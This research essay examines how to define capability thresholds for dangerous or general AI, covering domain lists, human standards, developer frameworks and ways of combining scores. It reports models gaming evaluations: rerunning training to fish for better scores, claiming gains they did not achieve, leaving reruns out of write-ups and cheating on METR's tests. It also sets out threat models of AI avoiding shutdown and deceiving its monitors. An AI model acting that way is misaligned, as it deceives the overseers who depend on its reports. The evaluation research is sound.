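Some critics would drop the comparison with people. They argue that an AI system's inability to do a task is reassuring only if the system would need that ability to do harm. A system with superhuman skill at strategy and persuasion might manipulate governments into a nuclear war even if it couldn't recognize an image or move a robot arm.

AI may also reach a result without the abilities that people use to reach it. When chess programs first beat grandmasters, the grandmasters probably still had better intuition, but the programs could search far more moves. Go programs that beat the best players had a blind spot that much weaker players could exploit once they knew about it. Someone who tested those programs on each skill a Go champion needs might have concluded that they were not ready to win.

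The same critics think that a human-level threshold becomes less useful as systems approach it. Because abilities improve at different rates, the first system to meet a strict rule (k = n), which requires human-level ability in every domain, would already be far above that level in most of them. The critics would set separate thresholds for the outcomes people care about, such as faster research or economic upheaval. If AI could do only 80% of jobs, the upheaval would still be enormous, but there might be no system that met the strict rule.

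Matching people in most domains might not be enough to make a system dangerous, either. A system that only predicted what a skilled person would do next, and then did it, might behave no worse than the people it imitated. This assumes that the imitation stays accurate in situations unlike those in training. It also considers only one copy of the system, while Karnofsky's argument depends on hundreds of millions.

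Comparing AI with people still has some value. People designed locks, passwords, audits and elections to withstand other people, so a system that outperforms the best human attackers is likely to get past defenses that have worked until now. This is a reason to compare AI with people on the tasks those defenses are meant to stop, but not on unrelated tasks such as laundry.

### Abilities that confer power

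Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, takes a middle position in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith is concerned with systems that have three properties:

- advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world when done at a high level
- agentic planning, meaning that they make and carry out plans toward objectives, using a model of the world
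- strategic awareness, meaning that their model of the world represents reasonably well what they could gain by having power over people and their surroundings

Carlsmith's examples of tasks that confer power are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. In the schema, these are the list of domains, and H is the best human. The phrase "some set" leaves open the number required (k), since it could mean one very powerful ability or several weaker ones. Planning and strategic awareness are both required, and a simple count of domains cannot express that.

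This makes the criterion easier to meet than a strict breadth threshold and harder to meet than a single benchmark. A system could satisfy it despite failing at housework and most school subjects. Playing perfect chess would not be enough, because chess confers almost no power. The criterion is also less demanding than Bostrom's superpowers, which require a system to outdo the rest of the world's combined efforts.

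The main difficulty is deciding which tasks belong on the list. Skill at breaking into computers gives a system more power when hospitals, banks and armies depend on vulnerable software, and less once someone has fixed it, so the list would need regular revision. Requiring a system to beat the best humans may also be too strict if Karnofsky is right that large numbers of human-level systems could be dangerous together. Carlsmith's three properties describe a system that seeks power for itself, so they do not cover a person who uses a model as an adviser on weapons.

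Carlsmith and Transformer therefore disagree about whether loss of control requires AGI. Transformer says it does, while on Carlsmith's account a system could take power despite gaps that disqualify it as AGI. The disagreement matters most for a system that is very good at strategy, persuasion and engineering but poor at, say, long-term memory. Evaluators could test whether such a system can make up for the weakness, perhaps by keeping written notes.

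### AI research as the hard case

AI research is hard to classify because it looks like a single skill, but a system good enough at it could build successors with whatever abilities it lacked. Bostrom included intelligence amplification among the superpowers for this reason. Two studies from late 2026 seem at first to disagree about how close AI is to building such successors.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks from August to October 2026 and interviewed staff about 15 times. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the benchmark evidence, which gave a speedup of 1.9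 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that estimate. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

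The two figures could both be right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and people did the other 45% at their old speed, the overall speedup would be

1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2

The work that AI cannot yet do would then set the pace, and improving the model's strongest skills further would barely help.

METR had several reservations about its estimate. The underlying index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details would help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders therefore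 have to rely on METR's judgment, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's team had some disagreements.

Epoch AI instead tested whether a model could carry out a whole research project alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a model that had already had its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor (the kind of chip used for AI) and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes.

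Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for the method's much slower training and left out gains from repeated runs. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, though the model reported that it had. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

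Newer models whose training data probably described the human method still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to use it and gave up after several experiments failed. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. The test covered only one invention, and a model might do better on another.

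The two studies are compatible, because METR measured people and AI working together while Epoch measured AI alone. METR heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. It also had data on unreleased models, which may be better at research than the ones Epoch tested. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* used two case studies to reach a conclusion similar to Epoch's, and warned that most tests of AI research cover only narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check.

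AI research also requires several skills. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind and failures were independent, an agent working alone would finish it about 7% of the time. Success rates are rising quickly, and for research tasks that take a person four to eight hours, they went from 13% in March to 35% in October.

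It is less clear that automated research would fill the gaps in a jagged profile. Developers can improve a model most easily where a program can check its answers, as in mathematics and coding, and METR measured progress on tasks of this kind. Persuasion and judgment are harder to score, so faster research might raise the strongest abilities first and make the profile more jagged for a time. A system good at AI research would be dangerous in the way Bostrom feared only if it could also find a way to train abilities that nobody yet knows how to score.

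### How developers set thresholds ability by ability

The three leading developers already have frameworks that set a separate threshold for each dangerous ability, and all three count AI research as one of those abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has critical levels for both AI self-improvement and cybersecurity. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and concluded that the model did not reach the critical level for self-improvement and could not fully automate AI research.

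Google DeepMind's thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, include one for automating machine-learning research and another for accelerating it. According to FutureSearch, DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote after reading the November report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed this threshold already. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where Anthropic stood relative to the policy.

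A threshold for acceleration differs from the others because evaluators compare a developer's current pace with its earlier pace. They don't need a list of domains or a human standard. The result depends on how a company uses its models as well as on what the models can do. Two companies with the same model could get different results if one gave its researchers far more computing power to run it.

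Separate thresholds have the practical advantage of helping a developer decide what to restrict. A developer that finds dangerous cyber ability can limit that ability to trusted users, as OpenAI did with Astra. A developer that knows only that its model matches people in seven domains out of ten cannot tell what to restrict.

### What a list of separate thresholds can miss

A system can fall just short of every threshold and still complete a harmful project by combining its abilities. Suppose a project needs five abilities, the threshold for each is a 95% success rate, and failures are independent. A system that succeeds 90% of the time at each would cross no threshold, but it would complete the project 59% of the time. A system that succeeds 96% of the time at one and 30% of the time at the other four would cross a threshold, but it would complete the project less than 1% of the time.

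Developers could lower the threshold for each ability, but this would also restrict many systems that are strong in one ability and harmless overall. They could instead test whether a system can carry out a whole project, which would measure the combination of abilities directly, but only for projects the testers had thought of. A breadth threshold is cruder, but it could catch combinations that nobody has thought of.

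A threshold can also be set too high. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the report's argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate AI research. METR's November findings describe such acceleration, with progress roughly doubling in speed while people still directed the research. Google DeepMind's separate level for acceleration is meant for this situation, which a threshold at full automation would not have covered.

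Frameworks miss some harms because nobody listed them. A framework that covers weapons, hacking and AI research would not have flagged GPT-4o's flattery. Adding abilities to the list would help with harms that people have already seen, but evaluators would then have more to measure, and even one ability can be difficult to measure.

METR's test of Sol shows how difficult it can be to measure a model's ability. METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. Buntz reports an estimate of about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable, but it still concluded that Sol was below the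 critical level for self-improvement.

The table sorts the dangers by what the AI system must be able to do and what makes up for the abilities it lacks. Loss of control appears under two headings because the sources disagree about it.

| Danger | What the AI needs | What makes up for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Helping an expert develop a biological weapon | One ability | The expert's training, planning and laboratory work |
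| Helping a beginner develop one | A particular set: biology, clear explanation, troubleshooting and planning | The beginner's motive and physical work |
| A cyberattack that a person directs | One ability | The person's choice of target and use of the stolen access |
| Emotional manipulation of users | One ability | A company that offers the model to millions of people |
| Faster AI research with people in charge | A particular set: coding and running experiments | Researchers' ideas and judgment |
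| Fully automated AI research | A particular set: the above, plus choosing ideas and checking results honestly | Computing power |
| Loss of control, on Carlsmith's account | A particular set: planning, strategic awareness and some tasks that confer power | People or tools that the system can hire, persuade or take over |
| Loss of control, on Transformer's account | Wide breadth | Nothing |
| A population of AI workers that could overpower humanity | Wide breadth | Large numbers, which make up for ordinary skill |

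## Choosing the domains and the human standard

The arguments that depend on breadth do not list the abilities to test. Karnofsky's requires a system that can do whatever a person could do from a computer, which covers thousands of tasks. Researchers have based usable lists on human psychology, the demands of tasks, paid work, or the steps of a particular threat. The choice of list can greatly change the result. In late 2025, one model came close to matching experts on a list of office tasks, while the best AI agent failed more than 97% of the projects on a list of freelance work.

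### Ten domains from human psychology

For more than a century, psychologists have given people large sets of tests and looked for scores that rise and fall together. If people who do well on one kind of test also tend to do well on another, both may draw on the same ability. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges these abilities in three layers. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the top layer is a single factor for general intelligence, the middle layer contains broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing, and the bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities. By the 2000s, publishers had revised almost all the major clinical intelligence tests to reflect CHC theory.

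The psychologist Kevin McGrew lists 16 broad human abilities. *A Definition of AGI*, which McGrew wrote with Dan Hendrycks and others, turns them into ten domains for AI. It leaves out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell, touch and movement. It also leaves out specialized knowledge, such as a virologist's, because the paper concerns abilities that well-educated people commonly have. Long-term memory becomes two domains, one for storing new information and one for retrieving old information.

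The human standard is a well-educated adult. Each domain is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. The table gives a sample task from each domain and the published scores of two OpenAI models.

| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
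| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Fit a trip to three cities around flights and a meeting | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person introduced yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
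| Visual processing | Pick out the rotated copy of a shape | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Multiply three small numbers quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities, each worth some of the domain's points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for adaptation. A sample test of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person matches each new card to one of four others by color, shape or number. They aren't told which of the three to use, only whether each match was right. After a run of correct answers the rule changes without warning, and they have to stop using the old one and find the new one. GPT-5 did not earn the point for adaptation.

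People grade the tasks by hand, using the best tests available at the time, so different graders may reach different totals. This makes the definition harder for a developer to train against than a fixed benchmark, but also harder to write into a rule.

### The missing memory, and scores since GPT-5

GPT-5 scored zero in only one domain, long-term memory storage. The tests include summarizing the end of a novel draft that the user shared the day before and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. *A Definition of AGI* compares the weakness to amnesia and calls it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI, because a system that cannot keep learning needs the same background every time.

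The published scores are out of date. In August 2026, the project's website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, but other tests show progress in some of the domains where GPT-5 was weak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 92.7% on a test of finding items on a computer screen and 96.3% on retrieving details from texts of up to a million tokens, compared with 76.9% and 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests adapting to unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels it completed, according to the trade magazine R&D World. None of these results converts into a score out of 100 on the ten domains.

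Memory storage is harder to judge. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when its context window (the text it can take in at once) fills up, and can search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature. *A Definition of AGI* would class it as a "capability contortion", the use of a strength to cover a weakness, and argues that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. On this view, a real fix might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's internal settings as it learns. For a threshold about danger, an evaluator should still give a system credit if its notes let it recall last week's plan and act on it.

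In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) gave a 50% chance that a system would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, later said that newer models had increased his confidence in this forecast.

The strongest argument for the psychological list is that its structure predates the dispute about AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that anyone who wants to drop a domain after a model fails it must openly revise the definition. The paper also notes that psychologists did not make the later choices, such as how to adapt the tests to AI, how to weight the domains and who certifies the result.

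The list is less suited to measuring danger. Planning is worth one point in 100, the same as a sense of rhythm, although a system that cannot plan is unlikely to take control from people. The list has no domain for persuasion or computer security. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) distinguishes what a system can think, which a CHC list covers, from what it can reliably do. It proposes measuring autonomy, tool use, social coordination and physical action separately. A model could therefore move from 57% to 100% on the list by improving its hearing, drawing, memory and reaction times, and still be unable to run a long project without help.

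### Abilities that tasks demand

ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", begins with tasks instead of people. It has 18 scales, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of different sciences, and its developers published it in *Nature* in 2026. An evaluator uses it in three steps:

1. Rate every task in a collection of benchmarks on each scale, using written criteria for what a low or high demand looks like.
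2. Run a model on the tasks and plot how often it succeeds as the demand on each scale rises. This gives the model's level on that scale.
3. Compare the model's levels with the demands of a new task to predict whether it will succeed.

The third step lets researchers check how well the scales work. They tested the predictions using AUROC, the chance that a task the model solved had received a higher forecast than one it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On kinds of task not used to make the forecasts, the forecasts for 15 models scored between 0.73 and 0.85.

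Rating tasks in this way can also show that a benchmark measures something other than what its name suggests. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to measure with those their tasks demand. The best match scored 40%, and nine benchmarks scored zero. A list of domains built from the titles of existing benchmarks could easily cover the same few abilities several times and miss others.

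The team doubts that a list of human abilities will fit AI. Psychologists identified those abilities using factor analysis, the statistical method behind CHC theory, which detects only abilities in which the test-takers differ. If every model in a group scored zero for storing memories, an analysis of their scores would not reveal memory as an ability. Human abilities keep much the same structure over time, so psychologists could refine one list for decades, but developers release more capable models every few months. AI may also need different tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults.

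This objection is stronger against a list derived from AI scores than against one borrowed from psychology. The CHC list includes memory storage whether or not models differ in it, so using the list revealed GPT-5's score of zero. The list is more likely to omit an ability that almost every adult has and that AI might lack, because people would not differ in it enough for psychologists to notice.

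ADeLe has gaps too. Its first version, from March 2025, covers language models released by then, such as OpenAI's o1, so its results do not describe today's agents. To turn it into a breadth threshold, someone would have to choose a passing level on each of the 18 scales. The ADeLe Team found that the initial choice of scales matters less than one might expect, provided evaluators then check which scales predict success. This check would be useful for any list of domains, but evaluators would still have to decide which successes to predict.

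Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would avoid a fixed list altogether. They imagine an engineer who designs a robot for handball and badminton and finds that it fails at polo. In their view, a fixed set of tests encourages the same mistake, and a model's generality is better defined as its average performance across a whole environment of tasks:

G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

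Here f_M(t) is the score of model M on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q describes how often each task comes up. But choosing Q amounts to choosing a list of domains. If Q makes hacking one task in a million, a model could go from useless to superhuman at hacking and raise its average score by at most a millionth.

Dhar and colleagues recognize that two models with the same average can fail at very different tasks, so they add a measure of how tightly a model's successes cluster along a scale of difficulty. This measure can't set a threshold by itself either. If one model solves every task up to difficulty 1, another solves every task up to difficulty 4, and neither solves anything above its limit, the formula rates the weaker model eight times as general.

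### Paid work

Researchers can choose domains from the work that employers and clients already pay for. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, each sector contributes more than 5% of gross domestic product, and the occupations are well paid and consist mostly of knowledge work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, which include a report to a police chief on buying new rifles. Other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

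Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported in October 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals. Models did best when the prompt contained everything they needed, and worse in occupations that depend on building relationships over time or working out what a client really wants. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described a second version, GDPval v2, built from longer workflows in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the models tested, 6.2 percentage points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Because that gain compares two models, it doesn't show how far either is from a human professional.

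The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, instead uses complete freelance projects, such as architectural plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and product designs. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects collected from freelancers on Upwork, each with the client's brief, the files and the finished work. Half the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

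The best agent passed 2.5% when the index launched. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise may come from better support, since the launch tests allowed $30 of computing per task, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and had a second AI agent criticizing its drafts.

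Even so, Fable 5 failed about five projects in six. One of its better efforts, a redesigned engagement ring, still had crude prongs around the stone. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that did not come from its 3D model, which was malformed. The models did no worse on longer projects than on shorter ones. They finished in minutes some work that would take a person hours, but could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. A threshold for work would need to include many kinds of job, because success at long tasks in one field does not imply success at short ones in another.

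Epoch AI tried a third version, using its own staff's regular work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks such as graphic design and planning research. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. The follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that no model met an employee's standard, not even the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

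Lists of work fit Karnofsky's argument best, since a population of AI workers is dangerous only if its members can do the work. They also make the human standard concrete, because a professional has already completed each task. But the Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, jobs that require talking to clients, and projects whose results take a long time to judge. It therefore leaves out negotiating, teaching and managing people, although a system would need similar skills to recruit human helpers. A list weighted by wages or economic output will also give little weight to dangerous abilities that people are rarely paid to use, such as the ability to overthrow a government.

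### Working back from a threat

Some evaluators begin with the harm they want to prevent. *A Definition of AGI* names several kinds of AI that could matter strategically before or after AGI arrives, including "self-sustaining AI", which could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. An evaluator could turn that description into a list of domains by writing down what such a system would have to do and who would try to stop it.

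| Step | Domain to test | Whom the system must match |
|---|---|---|
| Get money | Business or fraud | Competitors, or a bank's fraud team |
| Rent or steal computers | Computer security | A cloud provider's security staff |
| Avoid being shut down | Strategy and deception | The people monitoring it |
| Keep going for months | Planning and long-term memory | A competent project manager |

This list is much shorter than the psychological one, but it includes abilities that the other omits. It leaves out musical judgment, drawing and most school subjects because a system could fail at all of them and still survive on its own. It also sets a human standard for each domain, based on the people whose work would stop the system.

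A rule could also combine OpenAI's separate thresholds for dangerous abilities. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language news report, gives OpenAI's ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November 2026. Both models reached the critical level in cybersecurity and the high level in biology and chemistry. Astra was also the company's first public model to reach the high level in AI self-improvement. A rule requiring at least the high level in all three categories would therefore cover Astra but not Sol.

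A threat list, like the separate thresholds, misses harms that nobody foresaw and needs regular revision, while the ten psychological domains can stay fixed for years. It is probably most practical to make the abilities on the threat list compulsory and use a broad list of work or cognitive abilities to look for strengths that the threat list overlooks.

### Typical adult, professional or best expert

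"Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023) was an early attempt to define the human standard using percentiles. It compares a system with skilled adults, so its 50th percentile can be far above the ability of a typical adult. The difference is largest in fields that most people never study.

Suppose one system takes tests in five domains, each marked out of 100. The scores below are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

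| Domain | System | Median adult | 90th-percentile professional | Best expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 97 | 15 | 80 | 95 |
| Programming | 90 | 2 | 85 | 98 |
| Legal drafting | 70 | 20 | 85 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 65 | 50 | 80 | 93 |
| Project planning | 60 | 40 | 82 | 95 |
| Domains reached | | 5 | 2 | 1 |

If the threshold requires all five domains, the system crosses it only when the standard is the median adult. If it requires only two domains, the system also crosses it at the professional standard, but not at the standard of the best experts.

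Each standard has a problem. Beating the median adult at programming means almost nothing, because the median adult cannot program. A professional standard works well for legal drafting but has no obvious meaning for basic memory, because no profession is based on remembering things like yesterday's conversation. The best-expert column describes five different people, so a system that matched all of them would be well beyond any individual's ability.

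A standard that sounds average becomes demanding when it applies to many domains at once. In one of Burnell and colleagues' profiles, a system scores above the human median in all ten of their faculties. If the faculties were independent of one another, one adult in 1,024 would do the same. Real abilities are correlated, so more people would pass. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, the share would be one in 11. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but acknowledges that a 100% score describes somebody highly proficient in every domain, which a college degree does not guarantee.

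Whether an AI counts as human-level can depend on how the standard is worded. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in November 2026, Ethan Mollick defined AGI as AI that does most computer-based intellectual tasks as well as most human experts, and judged that Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. The same month, Hong found that the model did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. These judgments can both be right, because a model can meet Mollick's definition while failing at some tasks and doing worse than some experts, but an employer needs work it can use.

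The human standard should depend on the argument for danger. The right comparison is a competent employee if the worry is Karnofsky's population of remote workers, and the guards themselves if the worry is a system that defeats them. The schema in the first section allows a different human standard, H_i, in each domain, so a single threshold can use a well-educated adult for memory, an employee for project work and a skilled defender for computer security.

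### Whether a human test means the same for a machine

Psychologists know a good deal about what their tests measure in people, but that knowledge may not carry over to AI. For example, repeating a list of 30 words is hard for people because their memory is limited, but a model that can reread the list may not need to remember it.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapted three human tests for AI models. One was the card-sorting test. In another, Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker identifies the piece missing from a grid of patterns. In the third, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to reopen empty ones. The models had no memory between moves, so the researchers gave them a record of every earlier move.

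People and models found different parts of the tests hard. On the difficult picture version of the box test, eleven people had trouble remembering where they had looked, scoring 0.878 out of 1 without a record and nearly 1 with one. The models had trouble using information already in front of them. Several models' scores fell nearly to zero even with the full record, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added a written description to the pictures. On the pattern test, people did much better with pictures than with text (81% against about 44%), while the models did better with text.

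The researchers reply that the adapted tests still target the same abilities. Their case is strongest for card sorting, because the hidden rule never appears in the record and a model has to infer it as a person does. Their case is weaker for the box test, because working memory involves both holding and manipulating information, and the record removes the need to hold it. Haznitrama and colleagues accept that this version is not fully equivalent to the human one. A fair comparison would give people the record as well, which the researchers did in a separate condition.

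A small change in a test's format can also determine whether a model outperforms people. On the text version of the pattern test, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% with multiple-choice answers, above the human average of 43%. When it had to write its own answers, it scored 38.5%, below the human average of 44%. Only nine people took each version, far too few to set a human standard for a law or a safety policy.

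Developers can weaken a test further by training on questions like those in it. *A Definition of AGI* recommends rewording the questions, or asking similar new ones, to see whether the score drops.

A dangerous AI system may not need human methods, just as chess programs did not need human intuition to win. Evaluators should therefore judge a test by how well its scores predict success at the projects that would make a system dangerous. If models score high on a planning test but still fail at month-long projects, evaluators should replace the test, even if it predicts success well for people.

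## Combining the scores into a threshold

After scoring a system in every domain, evaluators need a rule for combining the scores to decide whether it meets the threshold. The rule determines how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another, which is called compensability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* lists the combining rule among the choices that human psychology does not settle and that can determine whether a system passes.

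### Four rules and two systems

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by the number of domains, so a ten-point gain has the same effect in any domain. The geometric mean multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root, so a one-point gain raises the result more in a domain where the score is low, and a single zero makes the result zero. The minimum is the lowest score. A count, the form used in the first section's schema, is the number of domains in which the system reaches a set score, by any margin.

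Suppose two systems take tests in ten domains, each scored from 0 to 1. System A scores 0.6 in all ten. System B scores 1.0 in six and 0 in the other four.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Geometric mean | 0.6 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0 |
| Domains above 0.5 | 10 | 6 |
| Domains above 0.7 | 0 | 6 |

B's mean is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.6, the same as A's, so the two systems look equally capable if only the averages are reported. A is far ahead on the geometric mean and the minimum. If we count the domains in which each system clears a bar, A leads when the bar is 0.5, but B leads when it is 0.7 because A clears it in none.

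Coarse marking can also change how systems rank. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives a system 0, 0.5 or 1 in each domain and combines the marks into one value for generality. If A's 0.6 were marked as 0.5 and the marks were averaged, A would score 0.5 overall and B would still score 0.6.

### The power mean

One formula, the power mean, covers every rule in the table except the count:

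M_p = ((1/n) Σ x_i^p)^(1/p)

Here x_i is the score in domain i, and p sets how much the low scores matter. When p = 1, the formula is the arithmetic mean.

The formula is undefined at p = 0, because the exponent 1/p would divide by zero, but it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. For very small p, x^p is close to 1 + p ln x, so the average of these terms is close to 1 + p times the average logarithm. Raising that to the power 1/p gives, in the limit, e to the average logarithm, which is the geometric mean.

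As p approaches minus infinity, M_p approaches the smallest score. A small number raised to a large negative power is enormous, so the smallest score's term dominates the sum.

For two scores of 0.9 and 0.3, M_p is 0.60 at p = 1, 0.52 at p = 0, 0.45 at p = −1 and 0.32 at p = −10. For system A, M_p is 0.6 at every p because all its scores are equal. For system B, M_p is 0.6^(1/p) at any positive p, which is 0.36 at p = 0.5 and 0.006 at p = 0.1.

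Values of p above 1 give more weight to high scores, and as p approaches infinity, M_p approaches the maximum score. Developers who set a separate threshold for each dangerous ability are in effect using a large p, since one high score is enough to trigger safeguards.

### Which system is more dangerous

The dangers described earlier need different numbers of abilities, so they rank A and B differently.

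| Danger | What decides it | More dangerous system |
|---|---|---|
| Helping an expert develop a biological weapon | The score in biology | B, if biology is one of its six strong domains |
| Helping a beginner develop one | The lowest score among about four abilities | A, unless B is strong in all four |
| A population of AI workers that must do everything themselves | The lowest score across most of the list | A |
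| A system that can hire people or use tools | Its strengths, plus whatever help it can get | Usually B |

If B's four zeros were assigned at random, B would have any given ability 60% of the time, but all four of the beginner's abilities only one time in 14.

The product rule for projects shows how much help matters. Suppose each score is a chance of success, failures are independent, and a project needs all ten abilities. A would finish the project 0.6% of the time and B never would. If helpers who succeed 90% of the time took over the four domains where B scores zero, B would finish 66% of the time. The same help in four domains would raise A's rate to only 3%. A rule that ranks A above B is therefore badly wrong when the systems have help, although it is right when they work alone.

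### From 57% to 24%

The ten-domain score in *A Definition of AGI* is an arithmetic mean. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a mean can make a system look general even when the system has no memory or cannot reason. Fourati argues that people's abilities depend on one another, and that a complex machine can do no more than its weakest part allows. Fourati calls the alternative "coherent sufficiency", meaning adequate ability in every domain.

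Fourati proposes averaging M_p over values of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing a single value. The minimum would be a poor measure of progress because it stays the same until the weakest domain improves, and even p = −1 gives uneven systems scores close to zero.

GPT-5's published scores, divided by the ten points available in each domain, are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The zero, for long-term memory storage, can't be raised to a negative power, so Fourati replaces it with a floor of 0.000001. The table gives M_p at five values of p, first for the published scores and then with the memory score raised.

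| p | Published scores | Memory at 1% | Memory at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 9% | 49% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 20% | 51% |
| 0 | 15% | 39% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 50% | 57% |
| 1 | 57% | 57% | 60% |
| Average over the range | 23% | 36% | 54% |

The last row uses the trapezoid rule, a standard way to estimate the area under a curve, in which the two end values count half:

(½ × 0 + 0 + 15 + 49 + ½ × 57) ÷ 4 ≈ 23

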